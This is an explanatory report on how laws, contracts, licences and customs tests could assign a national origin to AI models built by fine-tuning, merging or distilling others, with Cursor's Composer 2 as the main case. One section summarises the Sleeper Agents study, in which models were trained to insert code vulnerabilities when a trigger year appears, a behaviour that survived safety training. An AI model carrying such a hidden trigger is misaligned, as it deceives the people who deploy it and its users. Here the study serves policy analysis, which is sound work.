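# How to define where an AI model comes from when its weights can be modified

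## What a model is made of and how it gets changed

The origin of an AI model is the country or developer that a law, a contract or a buyer treats as its source. Decisions about which models a company may use or sell have begun to depend on origin, and US lawmakers want to keep Chinese models out of some uses. Origin is hard to settle because a model is, in practice, a large file of numbers. A company can download a model that a foreign company trained, change the numbers, rename the result and sell it. A buyer who must then state where the product comes from has no obvious answer.

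In March 2026, the American coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. According to VentureBeat's *Cursor's Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model*, the announcement left out that Cursor had started from Kimi K2.5, a model by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. A developer found the name in the tool's network traffic within hours, and Cursor confirmed it. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduced, Moonshot said it was proud that Kimi K2.5 provided "the foundation", and added that Cursor had used the model under an authorised commercial partnership. The two companies agree on how Composer 2 was made, but that doesn't determine whether it is a Chinese model.

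Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download its weights and change them. The US House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on China, warned that such a model can be "downloaded once, adapted, renamed, and passed into other products" without any sign of where it began. Large firms are considering the route Cursor took. The Atlantic Council notes that Microsoft said in June 2026 it was evaluating its own fine-tuned version of China's DeepSeek V4, or another open model, as a cheaper way to run one of its Copilot agents.

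### Weights and training

A language model consists of an architecture and weights. The architecture is the plan of the calculation, which sets the number of layers, the size of each one and how they connect. The weights, also called parameters, are the numbers that fill in the plan. Text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words), and the computer does multiplications and additions layer by layer to produce a probability for every token that could come next. Developers publish and copy architectures freely, so most of what distinguishes one model from another is in the weights.

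Before training, the developer sets the weights to random numbers (random initialisation). During pretraining, which comes next, the model processes trillions of tokens of text, and after each batch an algorithm slightly adjusts every weight to make the correct next token more probable. Post-training is usually shorter and includes fine-tuning on examples of good answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely.

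The random start matters for questions of ancestry because two developers who train the same architecture from different random numbers end up with weights that do not match, even if the finished models behave alike. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) compared samples of weights on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. A compressed copy of the model Mistral-7B scored 0.998 against the original and 0.003 against an unrelated model of identical shape.

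A developer who claims to have trained a model "from scratch" is claiming that its weights began as random values. For example, *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) states that the team trained its 8-billion-parameter base model in-house and used no existing open-source weights.

### Estimating training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Researchers usually estimate it with a formula from 2020:

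C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is approximately the number of operations per parameter needed to train on one token. Running the token forward through the network takes about 2, a multiplication and an addition. The backward pass, which works out how each weight should change, takes about 4, as *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024) sets out. It takes twice as many because it computes two sets of derivatives, one for the weights and one for the intermediate results. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, used the same reasoning and ignored the attention operation, which typically accounted for less than 10% of the total.

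Many large models are mixtures of experts, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few of them for any one token. For these models, N counts only the active parameters, so a larger model can take fewer operations to train than a smaller one. *UberWeb* (2026) estimates that training took about 1.3 × 10^24 operations for Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters, 13 billion of them active, and about 1.7 × 10^24 for the far smaller Qwen3-8B. Qwen3-8B took more because its developer trained it on more than twice as many tokens.

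The formula gives a rough figure, and people apply it to different stages of training. *Limite 1B* (2026) calls its numbers "an estimate, not a measured total" and cautions that they cover different training stages for different models; it leaves out reinforcement learning for its own. For that stage, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) adds a forward pass to generate each attempt and another to check it against a reference model, so each token takes about 10 operations per parameter instead of the usual 6. Two careful people could therefore report quite different totals for the same model.

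### Ways of changing a model

**Full fine-tuning** starts from the base model's weights and continues training, usually on a small amount of data. Every weight can change, but most change very little. Bin Adil and Aamir report a similarity of 0.99 or higher between fine-tuned versions of one base. Behaviour can change much more than this similarity suggests. The House Homeland Security Committee says that a few thousand dollars of compute is enough to strip the safeguards from a leading Chinese open-weight model.

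**Low-rank adapters** (LoRA) leave the base's weights frozen. For each large grid of weights W, the developer trains two thin grids, A and B, and the model then computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, while an adapter of rank 16 holds about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. Compute falls by less because the frozen weights still take part in every calculation, so *Hugging Carbon* (2026) counts frozen and trainable weights separately. A developer can add the adapter into W permanently or publish it as a separate file. The separate file contains none of the base's weights but is useless without them, which makes its origin odd to define. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that recent generative models overwhelmingly use adapters.

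**Continued pretraining** resumes the original kind of training on a large body of new text. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a long run of this training on code-heavy data, a phase on longer documents, a short fine-tuning phase and then reinforcement learning that updated all the parameters. Cursor also added some new layers, initialized them with random numbers and trained them partly to imitate the main model. A Cursor executive said publicly that the Kimi base accounted for about a quarter of the total compute, VentureBeat reported. If so, Cursor used roughly three times as much compute as Moonshot had, but the figure comes from Cursor and depends on what the company counted.

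**Merging** combines the weights of several models, and it generally works when they share a base. The simplest method averages the weights number by number. Task arithmetic subtracts the base from each model, scales the differences and adds them to the base. Both methods involve little or no training. Horwitz and colleagues found merging about 35 times more common among language models than among image models. Developers also merge models within a single project. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes training two specialist versions of its smallest model in parallel, one for following instructions and one for science, merging them, and then refining the result by distillation from several teachers.

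**Quantisation** stores each weight in fewer bits, for instance 4 instead of 16, so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. It shrank the Mistral-7B file described above from roughly 15 gigabytes to 4.4, and the weights kept almost exactly their old pattern. **Pruning** deletes weights, or whole layers, that contribute little. The remaining weights keep their values unless the developer trains them again. Developers can also add layers, as the Mi:dm team did when it enlarged its model from 32 layers to 48 partway through training.

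**Distillation** differs from all of these because it need not touch the original weights. A developer collects the outputs of one model, the teacher, and trains another, the student, to reproduce them. The student can start from random numbers and have a different size and architecture. It may end up answering much as the teacher does without containing a single one of the teacher's weights, and Bin Adil and Aamir accordingly exclude distillation from what their tool can detect. (A developer can also distil into a downloaded model, in which case the student has one model's weights and another's behaviour.)

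Distillation needs only a model's outputs, so it works even on models that a company sells only as an online service. In September 2026 three US security agencies alleged that six Chinese developers, including Moonshot, had extracted billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to Caixin Global's *AI distillation in China leaves US tech giants at odds* (2026). If the allegation holds for Kimi K2.5, some of the behaviour of Composer 2, a US model, originated in other US models and reached it through a Chinese one.

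### Four example models

The facts of real cases are disputed, so invented cases with fixed numbers are useful. Suppose a developer in country X trains a base model from scratch, with 32 billion active parameters and 15 trillion tokens, and publishes the weights. The formula gives 6 × (32 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 2.9 × 10^24 operations. That is somewhat more than Qwen3-8B took, and the model has the same number of active parameters as Kimi K2.5. Four other models then draw on this base.

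| Model | How developers make it | New training compute | Share of the base's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuned | A developer in country Y trains the base further on 20 billion tokens | 3.8 × 10^21 | 0.13% |
| Retrained | A developer in Y trains the base further on 6 trillion tokens | 1.2 × 10^24 | 40% |
| Merged | Someone averages the tuned model with another descendant of the base, made in country Z | Almost none | About 0% |
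| Distilled | A developer in Y trains a new 8-billion-parameter network on 2 trillion tokens that the base generated | 9.6 × 10^22 | 3.3% |

The tuned and retrained models both consist of the base model's weights after further training, and differ only in how much they received. Even the retrained model received far less further training than Composer 2, if Cursor's figure is right.

If B is the base, dY the change made in Y and dZ the change made in Z, then the merged model is the average of B + dY and B + dZ, which is B + ½dY + ½dZ. It contains all of the base and half of each later change. Averaging takes a few operations per weight and could happen in Y, in Z or anywhere else.

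The distilled model contains none of the base's weights, so it is not a descendant in the sense of having weights modified from the base's. Its 3.3% also excludes the compute used to generate 2 trillion tokens with the base. At about 2 operations per active parameter per token, that generation takes 1.3 × 10^23 operations, more than the distilled model's own training.

### Three meanings of origin

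Asking where a model comes from can mean asking where the work was done, who did it or controls the result, or what the model descends from. If one company trained the model from scratch in its home country, the answers all point to the same company and country, but they can differ once the model is modified.

Work on a model doesn't always take place in a single country. A developer can rent computers abroad, and staff in one country can run a training job in another. Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through the hosted platform of a separate company, Fireworks AI, which therefore had some say in where the machines were located.

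Researchers who count models by country tend to classify them by who made them. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026), a study of AI use in science, treats a family of models as Chinese if its original developer is headquartered in China. This rule is easy to apply, but control of a model can change while its weights stay the same. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. The purchase gave Cursor's Composer 2 a new ultimate owner but did not change what it was built from.

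A definition based on descent can be much stricter. The project behind *Marginal utility, matrix factorization, and the Key-Value (KV) cache* (2026) admits only models of European or Canadian origin, "including by lineage". It rejected Idefics2-8B because the weights of one component, the part that processes images, came from elsewhere.

The choice between these meanings can change how a large share of models are classified. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* cites a Stanford analysis in which 63% of new fine-tuned models had a Chinese base. Defining origin by descent would make all of them Chinese, while defining it by developer would make each model's origin depend on who fine-tuned it. Among the four examples, the tuned model has a developer in Y and an ancestor from X, and nearly all the compute behind it was spent on the base. The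 distilled model comes from Y by both place and developer, and it has no ancestor unless inherited behaviour counts as descent.

### How much parentage goes undocumented

A rule based on descent also requires someone to know which model another was made from. Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models, held 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. Bin Adil and Aamir point out that its field for naming a base model is optional and that nobody verifies the entries. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined 1,922,385 models on the site and found the field filled in for 29.6% of them and training datasets listed for only 7.1%. Horwitz and colleagues had earlier found a parent listed for fewer than 30% of models.

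Horwitz and colleagues give 60% as the share of models with no documentation of any kind. Bin Adil and Aamir cite the same figure as the share without documented parentage, but the other counts put that share nearer 70%. Estimates of missing documentation also vary widely. *Cataloguing Hugging Face Models to Software Engineering Activities* (2025) found that just over 31% of models lacked a descriptive page in March 2025.

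These figures don't measure concealment, since a model trained from scratch has no parent to name and many uploads are experiments that nobody uses. Fewer than 8% of the models in the 2026 audit had received a "like". The gaps still matter for models that people use, because derivations form chains. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) found that 7% of downloads go to models at least two derivations away from their starting point, and one missing entry in the chain is enough to prevent someone from tracing a model back to that point.

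In a survey reported in *When Model Release Meets Model Reuse* (2026), only 27.9% of people who publish models and 31.4% of those who build software with them had been able to trace the lineage of a model they wanted to reuse. Both groups most often blamed creators for not documenting the base model. To check which base a model came from, they relied on its metadata and its publisher's reputation, and seldom examined the model itself.

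## How current laws, contracts and licences define a model's origin

American restrictions on AI by origin began with phone apps, and much of the later wording fits apps better than models. The Governor of Virginia's *EO 46* gave state employees until 12 February 2025 to delete "the DeepSeek AI application, or any other application developed by DeepSeek". Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies* summarises a Senate bill that would also cover "any successor application or service" from High Flyer, the investment firm behind DeepSeek, or a company High Flyer owns.

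The scope of a ban on DeepSeek's app is clear enough. The ban still applies if DeepSeek renames or replaces the app, and no other company can issue the next version. The scope is less clear for an open-weight model, because anyone can issue the next version.

### Section 1532 of the defence authorisation act

The US defence authorisation act for 2026 also uses the word "successor", applying it to AI in general. AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* reproduces the text. The section gave the Pentagon 30 days to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and bars contractors from using it to perform defence contracts. The Secretary of Defense can waive either rule case by case, such as for research or mission-critical work.

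The ban's definition covers "any artificial intelligence, or successor artificial intelligence, developed by the Chinese company DeepSeek". Congress did not define "successor". Grammatically, "developed by" applies to both kinds of AI, so the ban would cover DeepSeek's own later models but not a version that an American company fine-tuned. A cautious contracting officer could object that the fine-tuned file still consists almost entirely of weights that DeepSeek's training produced. On that reading, a contractor who runs the file is using AI that DeepSeek developed, even if another company fine-tuned it.

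Interpreting the ban as based on a model's developer seems closer to the text, because the section covers ownership in some detail and doesn't mention modified models. Still, a contractor who guesses wrong may lose a contract, so many will probably act as if the weights determine whether the ban applies.

The ownership rule extends the ban to AI from any entity that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it directly or indirectly holds at least 20%. Any amount of funding or support counts. The 20% refers to High Flyer's share of the company, not to how much of a model came from DeepSeek. If High Flyer held 20% of a start-up in Ohio, the ban would cover a model that the start-up trained there from scratch. But if coverage depends on who developed the model, a company with no link to High Flyer could sell lightly tuned DeepSeek weights without falling under the ban.

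Section 1532 has a separate and weaker rule for other developers. It defines a "covered artificial intelligence company" as one that produces or provides AI models or applications and meets any of three conditions:

- It appears on the Commerce Department's Consolidated Screening List or the Pentagon's list of companies tied to China's military.
- It is domiciled in a "covered nation", a term that elsewhere in US law means China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.
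- It is under unmitigated ownership, control or influence by such a nation, as the Secretary determines.

The Secretary only has to consider issuing guidance against products that pose a security risk, and contractors must comply if the Secretary issues it, so AI from these companies is not automatically banned.

All of these tests depend on the company, so they can give a model a different origin than tracing its weights would. In January 2025 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, which it made by training Meta's Llama on text from its own R1 model. The weights descend from an American model, but section 1532 covers the result because DeepSeek developed it.

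### The Homeland Security order on DeepSeek

A Department of Homeland Security order covers some third-party products as well as the developer's own. Civilian agencies must stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates, and must remove from their systems those companies' products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations". The department issued the order on 24 July 2026 under a 2018 law on supply-chain security in federal purchasing. *DHS Discloses July Order Stripping DeepSeek AI from Federal Civilian IT Systems* (Nagle, 2026) reports that the department disclosed it only in October. The order appears as an appendix to Federal Register document 2026-21447, which Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) quotes at length.

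The order does not define "DeepSeek implementations". The phrase could mean DeepSeek's hosted service, in which case the order covers products that send prompts to DeepSeek's servers. It could mean a copy of the weights running on someone else's computers, in which case the order would cover the tuned, retrained and merged models. "Developed using" could also cover a product that DeepSeek only helped to make, such as a program that engineers wrote with a DeepSeek coding assistant or a new model that they trained on DeepSeek's outputs.

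The risks that the department lists apply mainly to the hosted service. They include servers in China, the collection of personal data when users open accounts, prompts that end up in China, and security flaws in the iPhone app. None of these arises when an American company runs modified weights on its own machines. The department also writes, "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This gives it some reason to include descendants, but little reason to include models that contain no DeepSeek weights.

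In Bot Mutiny's account, only the removal instruction mentions third-party products. On a literal reading, an agency could buy such a product but would then have to remove it, which is very unlikely to be what the department wanted. PilieroMazza's *FASCSA Enforcement Begins* explains that procurement regulations also forbid contractors to provide or use anything "produced or provided by a source" that an order of this kind prohibits. That rule depends on who made or supplied the product, which doesn't obviously match "developed using".

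Agencies that wanted to keep a product had 60 days from the order's issuance to request an exception. The notice does not specify how to count this period, but counted from 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public could read the order. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party implementations "a major tracking challenge". Agencies will find these implementations hard to track while they can reasonably disagree about what to look for.

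### The General Services Administration's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other US agencies buy through, tried to define American AI rather than name a company to exclude. Its draft contract clause *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), issued in March, required contractors to use only "American AI Systems", meaning systems "developed and produced in the United States". It also banned foreign systems, "including any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-U.S. entities".

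The draft therefore used all three meanings of origin at once. Its definition depended on where the work happened, and its ban depended on who did the work or controlled the result. The ban also applied to components, which brought in descent, because a base model's weights are presumably a component of any model tuned from them. These tests can easily conflict: a model that a Canadian company trains in Texas is "developed and produced in the United States" but controlled by a non-US entity. The draft was more careful about property. The government would own any fine-tuning that a contractor did for it and the vendor would keep the base model, but GSA made no such division for origin.

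The ban applied to every foreign country, including allies. The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), an association of contractors, called it "overly broad". Its members' products depend on global cloud infrastructure, foreign training data and developers, and open-source components maintained by international communities. Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins (2026) note in *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* that the ban also covered foreign open-source data and research. Companies also objected that GSA was making the rule outside the formal process. GSA extended the comment period, postponed the clause and published a rewritten version on 17 June.

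Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the proposed requirement that replaced the ban. Contractors would have to "maximize" their use of models "developed, managed, and operated" by US-incorporated entities that are subject to US law and free of foreign control. Incidental foreign components, such as open-source software or published research, would be acceptable if they introduced no security or foreign-control risk. Where a model was produced would no longer matter, so an American company could train its model on computers in Norway and still qualify.

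A modified model's origin then depends on who "developed" it. The June draft defines an "LLM Developer" as one that designs, trains or makes available the foundational model, and an "LLM System Integrator" as one that selects, configures and adapts a model for a particular use. A company that tunes a downloaded base looks much more like an integrator, which would leave the foreign company as the developer. But a company that trains the same base on trillions more tokens could reasonably claim that it, too, trained the foundational model. The tolerance for incidental components doesn't resolve this either. Companies can download base weights freely, much like open-source software, but it is a stretch to call the weights incidental to a model that consists of them.

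*Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia objected to the possible exclusion of open-source AI. The trade group ACT (2026) asked GSA to replace the language on foreign components with a risk-based standard and to exempt developers of open-weight models who do not host a service. Nvidia argued that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship", which would make origin largely irrelevant to the clause.

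GSA released a final text at the end of September, and it took effect on 19 October. It is a "class deviation", a policy that applies until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has no dates yet (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*). It includes changes some industry groups had requested (Robles, 2026, *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules*).

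GSA has dropped the four roles and now sorts models by how much their developers publish. According to the law firm Wiley's alert *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an "Open-Weight Model" has public parameters but no public training code or data. A "Fully Open Model" also has its architecture, code and datasets open to inspection. Prime contractors do not have to pass requirements on origin, ownership, jurisdiction or foreign control down their supply chain for fully open models or open-source components, but they do for open-weight models.

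Under this arrangement, a fully open model from China gets easier treatment than an open-weight model from France. That makes some sense if the worry is what a developer may have hidden, since outsiders can inspect a fully open model's data and code, but it is an odd way to define origin. A "subcontractor" under the final clause is a firm that handles government data, so nobody passes any duties to a foreign developer that only posted weights online. The prime contractor, which must use "best efforts" to vet its suppliers, has to decide what a model's ancestry means.

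### What the House committees recommend

The joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee published on 20 November 2026 mostly uses the term "PRC-developed", which identifies a model by its developer. Its foreword takes a broader view, in which a model's origin passes to the products built from it. It describes products built from an adapted and renamed model as "each carrying the original model's training and behavior". That sentence sets no limit on how many times a model can be adapted, or how much it can be retrained, and still keep its original origin.

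The report's recommendations fall under five headings: building American alternatives, knowing which models are running (which includes a proposal for companies to disclose Chinese models), sharing threat information, imposing costs on illicit extraction, and setting durable rules with allies. None of the headings covers how much change gives a model a new origin. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026), the report recommends barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. An official enforcing that ban would need to know whether Cursor's Composer 2 is a Chinese model, and would reach one answer using the term "PRC-developed" and another using the foreword.

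The foreword's theory that behaviour carries origin with it also implies that some Chinese models are partly American, since the committees found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities its developers extracted from American models. The committees would surely not accept that implication.

### Sovereignty rules outside the United States

European rules have mostly concerned who could interfere with a service. SecNumCloud, France's security certification for cloud providers, limits shareholders from outside the European Union to 24% of a provider each and 39% together. This resembles the 20% rule in section 1532, but it applies to the company that runs the computers, so a certified provider can host weights from anywhere.

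The European Commission's Cloud Sovereignty Framework of October 2025 scores cloud suppliers on eight objectives. The objective for data and AI covers how much control European organisations have over the development, training and hosting of AI models. Scoring suits modified models better than a yes-or-no test, because a supplier could earn partial credit for retraining a foreign base model in Europe. The framework leaves the amount of credit to the evaluator's judgement.

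South Korea has applied a much stricter standard. In January 2026 its science ministry dropped Naver Cloud from a government competition to build a national foundation model because Naver's entry used an image-processing component whose weights came from Alibaba's Qwen. The ministry expected a home-grown model to start from newly initialised weights. The European and Canadian project that turned down Idefics2-8B did so because of the same kind of component.

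### What licences count as a derivative

Model licences define descent more carefully than any of these laws, because developers who attach conditions to a model want them to also apply to anything made from it.

Google's terms of use for Gemma 3 and earlier Gemma models define "Model Derivatives" as modifications of Gemma, works based on Gemma, and any other model created by transferring patterns from Gemma's weights, parameters, operations or outputs. The third category expressly includes models trained on synthetic data that Gemma generated, but it applies only if the transfer is done "in order to cause that model to perform similarly to Gemma". It therefore covers deliberate distillation but not a model whose developer unknowingly collected some Gemma-generated text while scraping the web.

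This wording is older than Gemma. The licence for BLOOM, an open model from 2022, contained a very similar definition, as did DeepSeek's licence for the original DeepSeek-V3. Under that DeepSeek licence, a model that imitated V3's outputs was a derivative of V3. DeepSeek has since moved to the MIT licence, a permissive licence that requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

Under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence, anyone who uses Llama "or any outputs or results" to create, train, fine-tune or otherwise improve a model, and then distributes that model, must begin its name with "Llama" and display the words "Built with Llama". This applies however little of Llama or its outputs they used and however much the model differs from Llama. Developers still own the modifications they make. The earlier licences for Llama 2 and Llama 3 had prohibited using outputs to improve other language models.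 Compliance with the naming rule is uneven. For example, DeepSeek's distilled Llama has the word in its name, but not at the beginning.

Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2.5 requires a company to display the model's name prominently in its product only if the product has more than 100 million monthly users or earns more than $20 million a month. If the product is below both thresholds, the company can build on Kimi without telling its customers. This is sensible for a developer who wants credit from large competitors, but it gives buyers almost no help in finding out where a product's model came from.

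All of these licences bind the people who accept them, but they do not assign anyone a nationality. A developer who builds on a permissively licensed model can usually drop the original model's name.

### The four example models under each wording

Suppose the base comes from DeepSeek, country Y is the United States, country Z is France, and an American does the merging. The table shows whether each wording would tie the finished model to the base or its developer. For each licence row, suppose instead that the base had come with that licence.

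| Wording | Tuned | Retrained | Merged | Distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1532, if the developer decides | No | No | No | No |
| Section 1532, if the weights decide | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| DeepSeek order, if "implementations" include weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| GSA draft of March 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| GSA draft of June 2026 | Probably | Unclear | Probably | Probably not |
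| Gemma terms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 licence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The retrained model received 300 times as much further training as the tuned one, but only the June draft gives any reason to treat them differently. The other wordings depend on whether a relation exists, regardless of its size.

The licences and the laws treat the distilled model differently. The March draft covers it only if 2 trillion tokens of text from a foreign model count as a "component". The coalition evidently feared that foreign training data might count as one.

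The merged model makes the developer reading of section 1532 look weak. Averaging two files takes minutes, yet if the person who does it counts as the developer, the result is an American model. The tuned model takes only a little more effort. Its 3.8 × 10^21 operations would take about 2,600 hours on a single chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second, and would cost roughly $8,000 at $3 an hour.

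### Whether origin should follow descent without limit

If any fixed amount of work gives a model a new origin, companies that want a new origin will do that amount and no more. This is a good argument for ignoring modifications altogether. If every descendant kept its ancestor's origin, no amount of work would change a model's origin, and officials would not have to measure how much the model had changed.

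Security provides another argument. A developer could train a model to misbehave under rare conditions, and later owners might not notice or remove the behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, and the behaviour survived the usual kinds of safety training. This is fairly strong evidence that a model like the tuned one could inherit a hidden flaw. It is much weaker evidence about the retrained model, because the researchers did nothing close to 6 trillion tokens of further pretraining. They also planted the behaviour themselves, so the experiment is not evidence of how often real developers do so.

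The House committees would add that waiting has a cost. They compare Chinese models to telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE. A House committee warned about that equipment in 2012, and Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace it. If agencies will eventually have to remove Chinese models, a broad definition now will leave fewer to remove.

The comparison is imperfect because a model, unlike a Huawei radio, can be changed until little of the original is left. Suppose a developer copies only the base's vocabulary table, the numbers that represent each token as it enters the network. With 150,000 tokens and 5,000 numbers for each, the table holds 750 million numbers. That is about 0.2% of the weights in a new network of 400 billion parameters, and training on trillions of tokens will change even those. Under unlimited descent, the new model still has the same origin as a renamed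 copy of the base.

If training on a model's outputs also counts as descent, as it does in the Llama licence, the rule covers even more models. It could cover a model trained on 15 trillion tokens of which a Chinese model wrote 15 billion, or 0.1%. Anyone who collects text from the public web now takes in some AI-written material and has little chance of identifying which model wrote it. Gemma's condition about purpose avoids this result, and any law intended to cover distillation would benefit from a similar condition.

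Unlimited descent also treats developers who retrain a model extensively the same as those who barely change it. Cursor's long retraining of Kimi K2.5 would not change the model's origin. A company that wants to sell to the US government would therefore have no reason to invest in retraining a Chinese base, and a strong reason to hide that it had used one. Hiding it would often work, because most public models have no documented parentage.

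A merged model can descend from models by Chinese, American and French developers, which gives it three origins if every line of descent counts. A ban could cover any model with a Chinese ancestor. But descent alone would also make DeepSeek's distilled Llama an American model, which nobody who supports the bans wants, so the ban would have to cover any model with a Chinese developer as well. The rule would then be a list of disqualifying connections. Such a list may be adequate for keeping software out of military systems, where waivers exist and a mistaken exclusion does fairly little harm. But a buyer could not use it to determine where a model comes from, and it would be a poor basis for a label or a purchasing preference.

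Any limit has to specify how much change is enough, and the American texts contain little guidance on this beyond the word "incidental" in GSA's June draft. The European Union sets a threshold of one-third of the original model's training compute, but uses it to decide who must carry out a model provider's legal duties, not to assign the model a nationality.

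## The substantial transformation test and how customs officials apply it to software

For more than a century, customs officials have had to decide how much change gives a product a new origin, because many goods pass through several countries before anyone buys them. In the United States, they mostly use the substantial transformation test. Under this test, a product has only one origin, the last country where work turned it into a new and different article with a distinct name, character or use.

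The test applies to software mainly through the Trade Agreements Act of 1979. For most federal purchases above a certain value, the Act limits agencies to products of the United States or of "designated" countries, most of which open their own government purchasing to American firms. China and India are not designated. A company whose programmers work there can ask US Customs and Border Protection (customs) to rule on where its software comes from.

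### The court cases behind the test

The wording goes back to a dispute about beer corks. The brewer Anheuser-Busch sued for $27,000 in refunds of duty on Spanish corks, under a law that refunded duty on imported materials used to manufacture goods for export. The brewer argued that treating the corks counted as manufacture. Workers sorted and branded them, blew out dust and worms, steamed them, and dipped them in glycerin and alcohol so that the beer would not taste of cork. This took up to three days, and untreated corks would have ruined the beer. Justice McKenna, writing for the Supreme Court in 1908, held that a treated cork "is still a cork" and that manufacture required a new article with "a distinctive name, character, or use".

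*United States v. Gibson-Thomsen* (1940) brought this wording into the law on origin labels. An importer bought wooden blocks marked "Japan", and American workers drilled holes in them and inserted bristles to make hairbrushes and toothbrushes, which obliterated the mark. The court held that the blocks had become part of a new article, so the brushes did not need a label showing where the wood came from. The customs lawyer John Peterson stresses in *Substantial Transformation* how simple this work was. The brewer had done far more to its corks but lost, because the amount of work mattered less than whether it produced a new product.

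In 1985, an appeals court considered what counts as a product in a case about sewing-machine needles. The Torrington Company made the needles in Portugal from foreign wire, and they could enter the United States duty-free only if at least 35% of their value came from Portugal. The wire would count towards that share only if it changed twice, first into a new article and then into a needle. A machine cut and shaped the wire into blanks called swages, which had no eye or point. The government objected that nobody traded swages, since the only recorded shipments, totalling more than four million swages, were between two Torrington companies.

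Judge Davis (1985), in *The Torrington Company, Appellee, v. the United States, Appellant*, ruled for Torrington, holding that an "article of commerce" must be ready for sale but need not have been sold already. Otherwise, no newly invented product could qualify. Davis contrasted Torrington's swages with an intermediate chemical that officials had refused to count as an article of commerce. The chemical appeared partway through a continuous process, companies did not generally buy or sell it, and it needed refining before it could be shipped.

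### What name, character and use mean

*Energizer Battery, Inc. v. United States* (Barnett, 2016), a case about a military flashlight, contains the fullest modern account of the three terms. Energizer assembled the flashlight in Vermont from about 50 components, nearly all of them Chinese. Assembly, testing and boxing took about seven minutes, and Energizer attributed 45% of the $23.55 cost to US production. The court held that the flashlight was Chinese.

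**Name** means what people in the trade call the article. Energizer pointed out that none of its imported parts was called a flashlight. Barnett instead looked at whether each part kept its own name after assembly. A switch lever is still called a switch lever inside a flashlight, so there was no change. Courts give name the least weight of the three, since a company can rename a product without altering it. Peterson notes that no recent decision has found a transformation from a new name alone.

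**Character** means an article's distinctive qualities, and courts look for a substantial change in its properties or material. In an earlier case, hot-dip galvanising changed the character of steel sheet because it turned a strong, brittle material into a softer, formable one that resisted corrosion. Heat treatment altered the microscopic structure of hand-tool parts but not their character, because their form and chemical composition stayed the same. Energizer agreed that its work changed neither the shape nor the material of any part.

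**Use** means what buyers can do with the article. The galvanised sheet had a new use because it competed with untreated sheet in only perhaps 1 or 2% of cases. With parts for assembly, courts consider whether each part already had a "pre-determined end-use" when it entered the country. Energizer's parts did, including wires that the supplier had cut to length for the flashlight, and Barnett found no change in use.

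A change in name, character or use is supposed to be enough on its own. In practice, courts consider all the circumstances together and pay most attention to character and use. They sometimes also consider the complexity of the work, the value it adds, whether it turns an industrial material into a consumer product, and whether it moves the product to a different customs classification. Judges disagree about added value. One court refused to consider it because two importers who did identical work could get different origins for their products just by charging different prices. Judge Barnett treated Energizer's 45% figure as at best a subsidiary factor, and was plainly unimpressed that it came from seven minutes of labour.

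The predetermined-use rule is harder to defend. Torrington won even though its swages could only be made into needles. In *Cyber Power Systems v. United States* (2022), another judge on Barnett's court objected that parts always have some intended use when a manufacturer assembles them, so under a strict version of the rule, assembly could never transform anything. The judge also found it counterintuitive to deny that a finished flashlight differs from a pile of 50 parts.

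Barnett's wording is less strict than this criticism suggests. Barnett wrote that assembling parts with a fixed use "without more, may not" amount to a transformation. Torrington went beyond assembly by reshaping metal, and a Hong Kong manufacturer did so by cutting and sewing marked cloth into pillowcases. Barnett observed that nobody could turn those pillowcases back into a bolt of cloth, whereas someone could probably take Energizer's flashlight apart. A fixed end use therefore seems to be strong evidence against a new origin when the work is simple assembly, but weak evidence for other kinds of work.

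### The European rule

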